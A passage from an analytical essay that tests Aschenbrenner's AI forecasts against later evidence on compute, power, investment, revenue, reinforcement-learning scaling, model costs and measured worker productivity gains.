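Aschenbrenner's figures for 2030 are much higher than those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which extrapolates similar data. It projects that the leading system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, about a fifth of the cost and a tenth of the power he forecasts. One reason is that he allows 1 kW for every H100-equivalent throughout the decade. This is about right for Colossus 2 once cooling is included. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt rises by a factor of 1.34 a year, which over eight years would alone reduce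 100 GW to about 10 GW.

### Investment across the industry

Aschenbrenner's best guess was that total spending on AI would double each year, more slowly than he expected the largest cluster to grow.

| Year | AI investment worldwide | AI's power use compared with US electricity production |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 1 to 2% |
| About 2026 | $500 billion | 5% |
| About 2028 | $2 trillion | 20% |
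| About 2030 | $8 trillion | 100% |

He also wrote that investment could exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027.

Spending in 2026 has been higher than he forecast. After first-quarter earnings, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, up 77 percent from $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Fortune reported in July that Amazon had later raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

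Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate $670 billion for compute clusters alone, which is still a third above Aschenbrenner's figure and covers only America's biggest technology companies. To reach $1 trillion on their own in 2027, those four companies would have to increase their spending by another 38 percent. Aschenbrenner's investment figures have so far been too low, although many readers thought them extravagant.

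The later rows are harder to believe. Aschenbrenner defends his forecasts with historical precedents, such as British railway investment in the 1840s, which totaled about 40 percent of a year's GDP over a decade, an average of 4 percent a year. By his conversion, $1 trillion is between 3 and 4 percent of US GDP, which is within that precedent. The $8 trillion he gives for 2030 would be about 29 percent, or seven times the railway rate. His closest comparisons at that level are China, where investment of all kinds is over 40 percent of GDP, and countries that borrowed to fight the world wars.

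### The first $100 billion in AI revenue

He argued that companies would invest this much only if they expected it to pay, so he estimated when a big technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta would reach an annual revenue run rate of $100 billion from AI. He arrived at mid-2026 by "very naively" extending OpenAI's growth. Press reports had put OpenAI's run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, so it had doubled in six months. He supposed that it would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling at the same pace.

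The arithmetic is slightly off. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so a company that reached $10 billion in January 2025 would reach $100 billion in September 2026. If it started from the $2 billion OpenAI actually had in February 2024, it would get there in December 2026.

To show that the milestone was plausible, Aschenbrenner imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers buying an AI add-on for $100 a month, which would bring in $140 billion a year. He thought the add-on would be worth the price if it saved the average worker a few hours a month, but he named slow adoption as a major uncertainty.

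OpenAI is the best test of the trend, since he based it on OpenAI's sales.

| Date | Doubling every six months from February 2024 | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (trend for December) | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2025 (trend for December) | $25 billion | Over $20 billion |
| August 2026 | $64 billion | Over $40 billion |
| September 2026 | $72 billion | Nearly $70 billion |

The reported revenue figures vary in quality. Sherwood News took the 2025 figure from OpenAI's chief financial officer, and The Business Times reported the August figure. The latest comes from an Axios report, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. A rise from just over $40 billion to nearly $70 billion in seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two reports may count different things.

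If Axios is right, OpenAI's revenue was within a few percent of the trend Aschenbrenner called naive, after more than two and a half years. If the true figure is closer to $40 billion, OpenAI's revenue has doubled about every seven months and is well below the trend. In either case, it had not reached $100 billion by mid-2026. Anthropic's revenue was also below $100 billion, at $81 billion in October.

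Aschenbrenner's forecast, as worded, was about the established technology companies. Their AI revenue is harder to isolate because much of it comes from features added to cloud services and office software that customers already paid for.

Investment has therefore passed his forecast, while revenue has at best matched it. At the end of September, the reported run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic together totaled about $140 billion, less than a fifth of what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026. Aschenbrenner expected investment to run ahead of revenue, because companies must order chips years before they earn anything from the resulting models. But he expected investment to keep growing only if each round of spending paid off, and the returns on the 2026 clusters are not yet known.

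### AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast runs to the end of 2027, so nobody can score it yet. He also states it with varying confidence. He calls it "strikingly plausible", which could mean an even chance or less, but later in the same chapter he writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". He then warns that "the error bars are large", because developers might run out of data or fail to get beyond expert chatbots. In an addendum he says only that the most likely year should fall later this decade.

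A smaller forecast about benchmarks has come true. In June 2024, GPQA, a set of science questions, was among the hardest tests for AI models. The best model scored about 60 percent, and experts in the relevant field scored about 80 percent. Aschenbrenner expected models to master it within one or two model generations. Dubach lists scores of 88.4 percent for GPT-5 and 94.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

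Answering exam questions is only a small part of a researcher's job. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code at Anthropic in September 2026, which is more relevant to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI, but that definition covers everything a researcher does.

The heads of AI companies have given dates close to his. *The case for AGI by 2030* collects statements they made around January 2025, when Amodei expected powerful capabilities within two to three years and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Both men's companies benefit from such expectations.

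Outside forecasters mostly expect AGI later than Aschenbrenner does. As of July 2026, the combined estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

This disagreement is partly about definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Aschenbrenner's test is whether AI can do the job of an AI researcher, and he expects other jobs to follow soon because automated researchers would speed up progress. Someone who doubts that other jobs would follow soon could accept his date for automating AI research and still expect the institute's version of AGI decades later.

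### School ages and the missing quantity

Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with children "difficult and flawed" but uses it anyway. He says AI progresses at about three times the pace of child development, which is right if GPT-2 was equivalent to a four-year-old and GPT-4 to a seventeen-year-old. Adding another 13 years makes the 2027 model equivalent to a 30-year-old. Most 30-year-olds are not AI researchers, so the analogy can't settle whether the model could do an AI researcher's work.

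Rating models by school age also assumes that abilities arrive in a fixed order, as they roughly do in children. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam, which no high-school student can, but it could not work on its own for an afternoon. A model can be far ahead of a graduate in one respect and behind a child in another, so its average "age" doesn't show whether it has the abilities a job requires.

Adding the orders of magnitude from compute and algorithmic progress is sound only if the two gains are independent. They partly overlap because, as Ho and colleagues found, some methods help only at large scale. A developer who stopped buying bigger clusters would therefore also lose part of the algorithmic gain.

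Training with more compute also requires more data. Under the Chinchilla split, a training run with 100 times GPT-4's estimated compute would use a model of about 4 trillion parameters and some 80 trillion tokens. Aschenbrenner estimates that Common Crawl contains about 30 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. He cites research showing that repeating text helps less and less, with almost no benefit after 16 passes. He admits that a shortage of data might stall progress but guesses that developers will find a way round it, for example by having models practise on problems, as people do with a textbook.

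Unhobbling is even harder to add to the total, because its value depends on the task. In one study Aschenbrenner cites, human raters liked a small model trained on feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without such training, but that does not mean the small model knew as much physics. A survey by Epoch AI found that, on many benchmarks, tools and similar techniques helped as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. Aschenbrenner recognises the problem and leaves unhobbling out.

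Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on unhobbling, in particular the change from chatbot to agent. Five orders of magnitude of effective compute would produce a much better text predictor, but whether it could do a researcher's job depends on that change. He offers examples of it but no trend line, which leaves a gap in the argument.

Aschenbrenner presents progress on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, as a defeat for sceptics. When researchers released MATH in 2021, the best models solved about 5 percent of the problems. The researchers wrote that larger budgets would be an impractical route to strong results and that new methods would probably be necessary. A year later the best score was 50 percent, a faster rise than professional forecasters had expected. But the model that reached 50 percent, Google's Minerva, answered each question 64 times and gave the most common answer.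 The researchers had been too pessimistic about the timing, but they were at least partly right that better methods would matter.

### How long spending can grow

Aschenbrenner agrees that spending cannot keep growing at this rate, and makes this part of his case for AGI arriving early. He thinks a cluster costing $100 billion to $1 trillion is close to the most that companies or the economy can afford. After that, budgets could grow only as fast as GDP, at about 2 percent a year, so a tenfold increase would take 116 years. He also expects the gains from designing chips specifically for AI to run out, and algorithmic progress to slow once most of the suitable researchers work on it.

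Aschenbrenner infers that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. Suppose someone in 2020 thought AGI would need up to 15 more orders of magnitude, with every amount equally likely. He estimates that developers will add more than 10 in the 2020s, so two-thirds of the probability falls in that decade and the rest is spread thinly over later ones. The reasoning is good, but the answer depends on the starting range, and with a range of 30 orders only a third would fall in the 2020s. The argument also implies that if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, it may be a long way off.

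Physical limits could stop the growth before a lack of money does. Epoch AI examined four of them in 2024 and estimated the largest training run each would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
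| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay inside the computation. A model learns in steps, and each must finish before the next can start. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount this makes training less efficient. The data estimate is much higher than Common Crawl alone would suggest because it includes the rest of the indexed web, images, video, audio and some repetition.

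Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint and chips as the second. This is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, the same increase that Aschenbrenner gives for his 2030 cluster. He calculated that it would need 100 GW, while Epoch AI's figure is about 6 GW, which it reached as follows:

1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, on chips that needed 27 MW. The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger.
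2. Chips should become four times more efficient by then, and calculating with shorter numbers should double the efficiency again.
3. Training runs should last three times as long, which spreads the same work over more time.
4. These savings multiply to 24, so the run needs about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or close to 6 GW.

A 100 GW cluster would use a fifth of US electricity, which is more power than even Epoch AI's upper estimate for many sites combined. A 6 GW training run would need slightly more than Epoch AI expected one campus to supply, but several sites together could supply it. Aschenbrenner's compute forecast for 2030 is therefore more plausible than the power figure he attached to it.

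Aschenbrenner was right that power would be a tighter constraint than chips, but he probably underestimated how hard it would be to overcome. He proposed natural gas, and calculated that 1,200 new wells and about $100 billion of power plants could supply 100 GW. Modern gas plants take about two years to build, and he described the obstacles to building in the United States as "entirely self-made", meaning permits, regulation and climate commitments. Changing those rules would not shorten the wait for large gas turbines, which Dubach reports has since reached six years, with manufacturers' order books full through 2027.

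Developers have responded by looking for power away from the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would build and run their own power supply. The largest site operating in November 2026 draws little more than 1 GW, about a tenth of what Aschenbrenner's trend requires by 2028.

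Splitting a training run between sites would avoid the need for so much power in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run that uses spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants, with data centres built near each plant and connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Aschenbrenner had called this possibility a key uncertainty in 2024, because 100 small supplies of power are much easier to find than one enormous one.

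## GPT-4.5 and the shift of spending beyond pretraining

Aschenbrenner expected developers to use bigger clusters to train bigger models. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, made mainly by scaling up pretraining. It is the closest thing to a public test of what more pretraining alone would achieve by then.

### What ten times GPT-4's compute bought

OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for training compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts it at ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump". The team had to spread the run over several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute available.

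OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits improvements in architecture and optimisation as well as scale, and mentions new methods for the later stages of training. But OpenAI did not use the biggest new method of the time on GPT-4.5, which was training a model to reason at length before answering.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.5 had broader knowledge, made up fewer facts and followed users' intent more closely. The company compared GPT-4.5 with its standard model, GPT-4o, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model run on its highest setting.

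| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

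GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57 to 63 percent of cases, depending on the type of question. It also answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini. But o3-mini did much better at competition maths and at fixing software, even though it was much smaller.

GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to use. *GPT 4.5* lists a price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. In April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July, because the new GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower cost.

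### Diminishing returns or the expected gain

Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling had reached its limits. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns". In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the popular name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and saw this as "a big disaster", since Anthropic's model was smaller. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also smaller and did better in many areas, and suggested that the October 2023 cutoff of GPT-4.5's training data might be part of the reason.

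OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disagreed. The Decoder quotes him calling GPT-4.5 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". He said it performed as OpenAI would expect after another order of magnitude of compute, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's Llama 3 models to check whether GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 as much as its extra compute would predict. Meta released eight of these models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Its methods probably changed little in that time, so differences in the models' scores mostly reflect differences in compute. The analysis fits a curve to those scores and uses it to predict how much GPT-4 should gain from ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the predicted trend.

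However, the curve accounts only for compute, and GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4. If training methods improved threefold a year in that time, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier models, its effective compute was about 90 times GPT-4's. In that case, only matching the curve is slightly disappointing, for the same reason Finnveden gave for PaLM.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a broader comparison by combining many benchmarks into one score. It jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its published table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. GPT-4.1 scores 137.5, and Google's low-cost Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the same month as GPT-4.5, scores 135.8. The gaps between these two models and GPT-4.5 are smaller than the margins of error.

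Both sides have a point, because they measure returns differently. On a scaling curve, each further equal gain requires about ten times as much compute, and OpenAI probably got roughly the gain it paid for. Returns per dollar had been falling in this way since 2020, but by 2025 developers had found a much cheaper way to get a larger gain.

### How reasoning models use compute

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released its first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models need extra compute for reinforcement learning during training and for longer outputs during use.

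Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers software can check, such as maths and code. A common version has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for example 16.
2. Software checks each answer and gives it a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The developer's program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
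4. It then adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore start from a pretrained model that already solves some of the problems.

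Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer questions. A model that writes 30 times as many tokens needs about 30 times the compute. The developer pays for training once but for inference with every question.

DeepSeek used far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek then used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $200,000.

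DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model with a few more stages of training, scores 139.7. That small amount of extra training raised the score by more than six points, while GPT-4.5, with about 60 times DeepSeek-V3's compute, scores less than five points above V3. The index includes many maths and coding tests, so it probably undervalues GPT-4.5's wider knowledge. R1 also costs more to run than V3 because its answers are longer.

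### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored well above GPT-4.5. GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Before that, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend.

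According to Epoch AI, until 2024 developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which covers all later training. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost only another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training improves the model at least as much as tripling pretraining.

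By the same estimate, a developer could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In the example, the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The real saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had little data for its estimate. The dollar amounts are probably too low for GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI thinks it cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost roughly $500 million.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but reinforcement learning is slower with a large model because the model takes longer to write the practice answers. Reinforcement learning also requires many experiments and a large stock of suitable problems, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were already better at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, although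 Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

Epoch AI reached this conclusion from outside OpenAI, and it applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even if its final run was smaller.

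### Whether reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues published the first large study of how a model's success rate rises with reinforcement learning compute, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted an S-curve:

success rate = *R* + (*A* − *R*) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R* is the starting success rate and *A* is its ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve.

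They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. But the ceiling depended heavily on technical details. In one case, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that looked better at first fell behind as compute increased, so a developer who compares methods only in small runs can choose the wrong one.

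This is much weaker evidence than the loss curves. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from separate models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, while Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from the first half. Khatri's team also measured success on problems from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, for maths, such predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but they were less reliable for coding and planning.

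Amodei is more confident. In 2026 he told Patel that Anthropic sees "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training" on many kinds of task. He said scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training time, but gave no figures. This line is compatible with the S-curve of Khatri and colleagues, which is nearly straight in the middle, so the two differ only near the ceiling.

A regular trend can still be an expensive one. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that reinforcement learning gives poor value once a developer does a lot of it. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, both showing scores on AIME:

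- With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent.
- With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33 to 66 percent.

The second line is about half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude.

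Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, using other researchers' estimate that 100 times as much training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. By his rule, matching that gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He attributes the difference to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

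Ord argues that the gains from reinforcement learning have been cheap so far only because developers started out spending almost nothing on it. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost by about 9 percent if it starts at 1 percent of the cost of pretraining, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if the two already cost the same, as xAI suggested for Grok 4.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes with longer answers. But it considers Ord's figure of 10,000 uncertain, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best method improved more than twice as fast as an older standard one. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some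 tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute.

In October 2025 Ord expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase. By June 2026 the highest ECI score had risen from 150.3 to 162.5, showing no sign of a slowdown yet. He may still be right about the cost, because the improvement could have come from better methods, longer answers or more pretraining.

### Whether large pretraining runs pay off again

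In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining and post-training work together. They used chess because software can check every move. They pretrained small models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it solved the whole puzzle.

Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. More pretraining therefore makes later reinforcement learning more productive, which is a reason to expect developers to return to pretraining.

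For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget grew. But when a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning helped much less, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Reinforcement learning seems to have mostly made models more consistent at puzzles they could already solve occasionally, although on hard puzzles it sometimes led them to try moves they had almost never tried before.

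The largest pretraining runs in these comparisons used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would cost about $270 at Finnveden's 2020 rate. GPT-4.5 used roughly three million times as much compute, so the results are weak evidence about whether a billion-dollar run is worth the money.

The evidence from large models in 2026 is limited. Amodei told Patel that pretraining still brings gains but gave no figures. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute, which by one estimate was growing tenfold every four months, could not keep growing so fast. Once post-training takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking the prediction requires an estimate of the model's training compute, and strong performance doesn't prove that the pretraining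 run was large.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the price of an existing level

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training DeepSeek-V3 had cost about $5.6 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek noted that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Many people nevertheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending and wondered whether those companies were wasting their money.

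The comparison treats the cost of matching an existing level of ability as if it were the cost of reaching a new one. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI, slightly below the 134.3 of Anthropic's model from two months earlier. A company can catch up by copying what already works, but to go further it has to pay for experiments that may fail.

Amodei replied in early 2025 that a given level of ability gets about four times cheaper each year. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, a similar model a year later should cost about $7.5 million, and DeepSeek-V3 fits this fairly well. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had done good work but had not broken the trend.

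He also said that companies respond to falling costs by spending more, with budgets for new models rising about tenfold a year. The tenfold figure fits the data less well. Spending ten times as much at a quarter of the cost would raise effective compute 40-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest final runs grew 2.4-fold a year. With Amodei's fourfold saving, that would raise effective compute 9.6-fold a year, close to the 10.7-fold growth that Crox reported for 2020 to 2025. Even Anthropic's total compute bill grew only a little over fourfold in the first nine months of 2026.

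*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared what it cost users to run models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. The price of a given score fell about five- to tenfold a year, faster than Amodei's estimate.

Prices can also fall because competition reduces sellers' profits or because hardware gets cheaper. To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which any company can offer, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They found that better methods accounted for about a threefold improvement a year. Adding back a 1.3-fold gain from hardware, the rate Epoch AI has measured, gives about fourfold, the same as Amodei's estimate. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because Amodei was talking mainly about training and Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of use.

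Epoch AI's reply to Ord compares what two reasoning models needed to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in real work, so costs may really be falling more slowly.

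### Forecasting without the size of the final run

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Its later analysis gives 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that do not reason. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that they caused all of it, especially since the faster trend seems to begin a few months before o1-preview came out.

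Over the same period, the size of the final training run became a much poorer guide to how good a model was.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Under 10²⁶ | 141.8 |
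| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | 150.0 |

A ranking of these models by training compute would put GPT-4.5 first and DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom. Compute still matters when developers use the same methods, but methods changed so much in these years that the changes outweighed a tenfold difference in compute.

Extending the trend in scores would not have worked well either. The best model scored 127.6 in April 2024. At 8 points a year, the record would have reached about 145 by June 2026, but it was 162.5. That error is larger than the difference between the scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

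Forecasters can instead use a company's total spending on research compute, including experiments and reinforcement learning. This is a better measure of the company's effort, but few companies publish it, and no one has established a curve linking it to ability. A forecast also has to state how much inference compute the model may use, because the same model can score very differently with short and long answers.

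To predict economic value, a forecaster needs to estimate when a model will first be able to do a task and when it will become cheap enough to use. Suppose a model can first do a task in 2027, but at ten times what a worker would charge. If the price falls by a factor of five to ten each year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the model will match the worker's price 12 to 17 months later.

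## Measured gains for workers, firms and national economies

Cheaper models add to the economy only if people get more done with them. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has tested whether people get more done with models that took more compute to train. In a first experiment, described in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali randomly assigned each of 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no model at all. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They earned $10 for the set, plus $2 for each translation that experienced colleagues graded at least 6 out of 7.

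A text took about ten minutes without a model and just under seven with one. Among the translators who had a model, ten times as much training compute had these effects:

- The time per text fell by 12.3 percent.
- The average grade rose by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations.
- Earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1 percent.

The first figure, which expresses a saving of about 51 seconds as a share of the average time, depends on how one fits the data. When Merali fits the logarithm of time instead, the saving is only about 9 percent. The saving was also larger for translators who had been slower on a test without AI, at 21.1 percent compared with 4.9 percent for the faster ones.

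### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again using 13 models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included correcting a report, testing a statistical hypothesis and making slides. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if their work was graded at least 5 out of 7.

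The time per task fell by about 8 percent for each year of progress in the models. A tenfold increase in training compute cut it by about 6 percent, half the effect that Merali had found for translators. The compute estimate is not statistically significant. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 percent less time to 6 percent more.

Merali nevertheless uses the result to divide the yearly gain between compute and algorithmic progress. Time fell by 8.3 log points a year. Training compute grew about sixfold a year across his models, which at his estimated rate accounts for 4.8 of those points, and he attributes the other 3.5 to better methods. The paper gives compute's share as 56 percent in one place and 58 percent in another, but the compute estimate is so uncertain that the true share could be almost anything.

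The comparison is also flawed because Merali includes the people who had no model when he estimates the yearly trend, treating them as if they had one from November 2022, but leaves them out when he estimates the effect of compute. Some of what he attributes to algorithmic progress may therefore be the benefit of having any model at all.

On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people working alone got an average quality grade of 3.52. With a model they got about 4.35, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The models' unaided answers improved by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. People using one of the best models therefore handed in worse work than the model produced by itself, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. Translators, however, had produced better work with larger models.

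Models helped much less on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Access to a model raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on these multi-step tasks. Progress also seemed slower, with the time needed falling by 4.8 percent a year on multi-step tasks and 10.7 percent on analysis and writing. But when Merali adjusts for the participants' backgrounds, both figures are about 10 percent. The models could only read and write text in a chat window, and Merali warns that the experiment may therefore underestimate what they can do. The agents that companies used in 2026 can operate the software themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

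### What 100 times the compute would save

A hundredfold increase in compute is two tenfold increases, so each estimate applies twice.

| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved with 10 times the compute | 12.3% | 6% |
| Time saved with 100 times the compute | 23% | 12% |
| Time for an average task | From 6.9 to 5.3 minutes | From 26 to 23 minutes |
| Extra tasks per hour | 30% | 13% |

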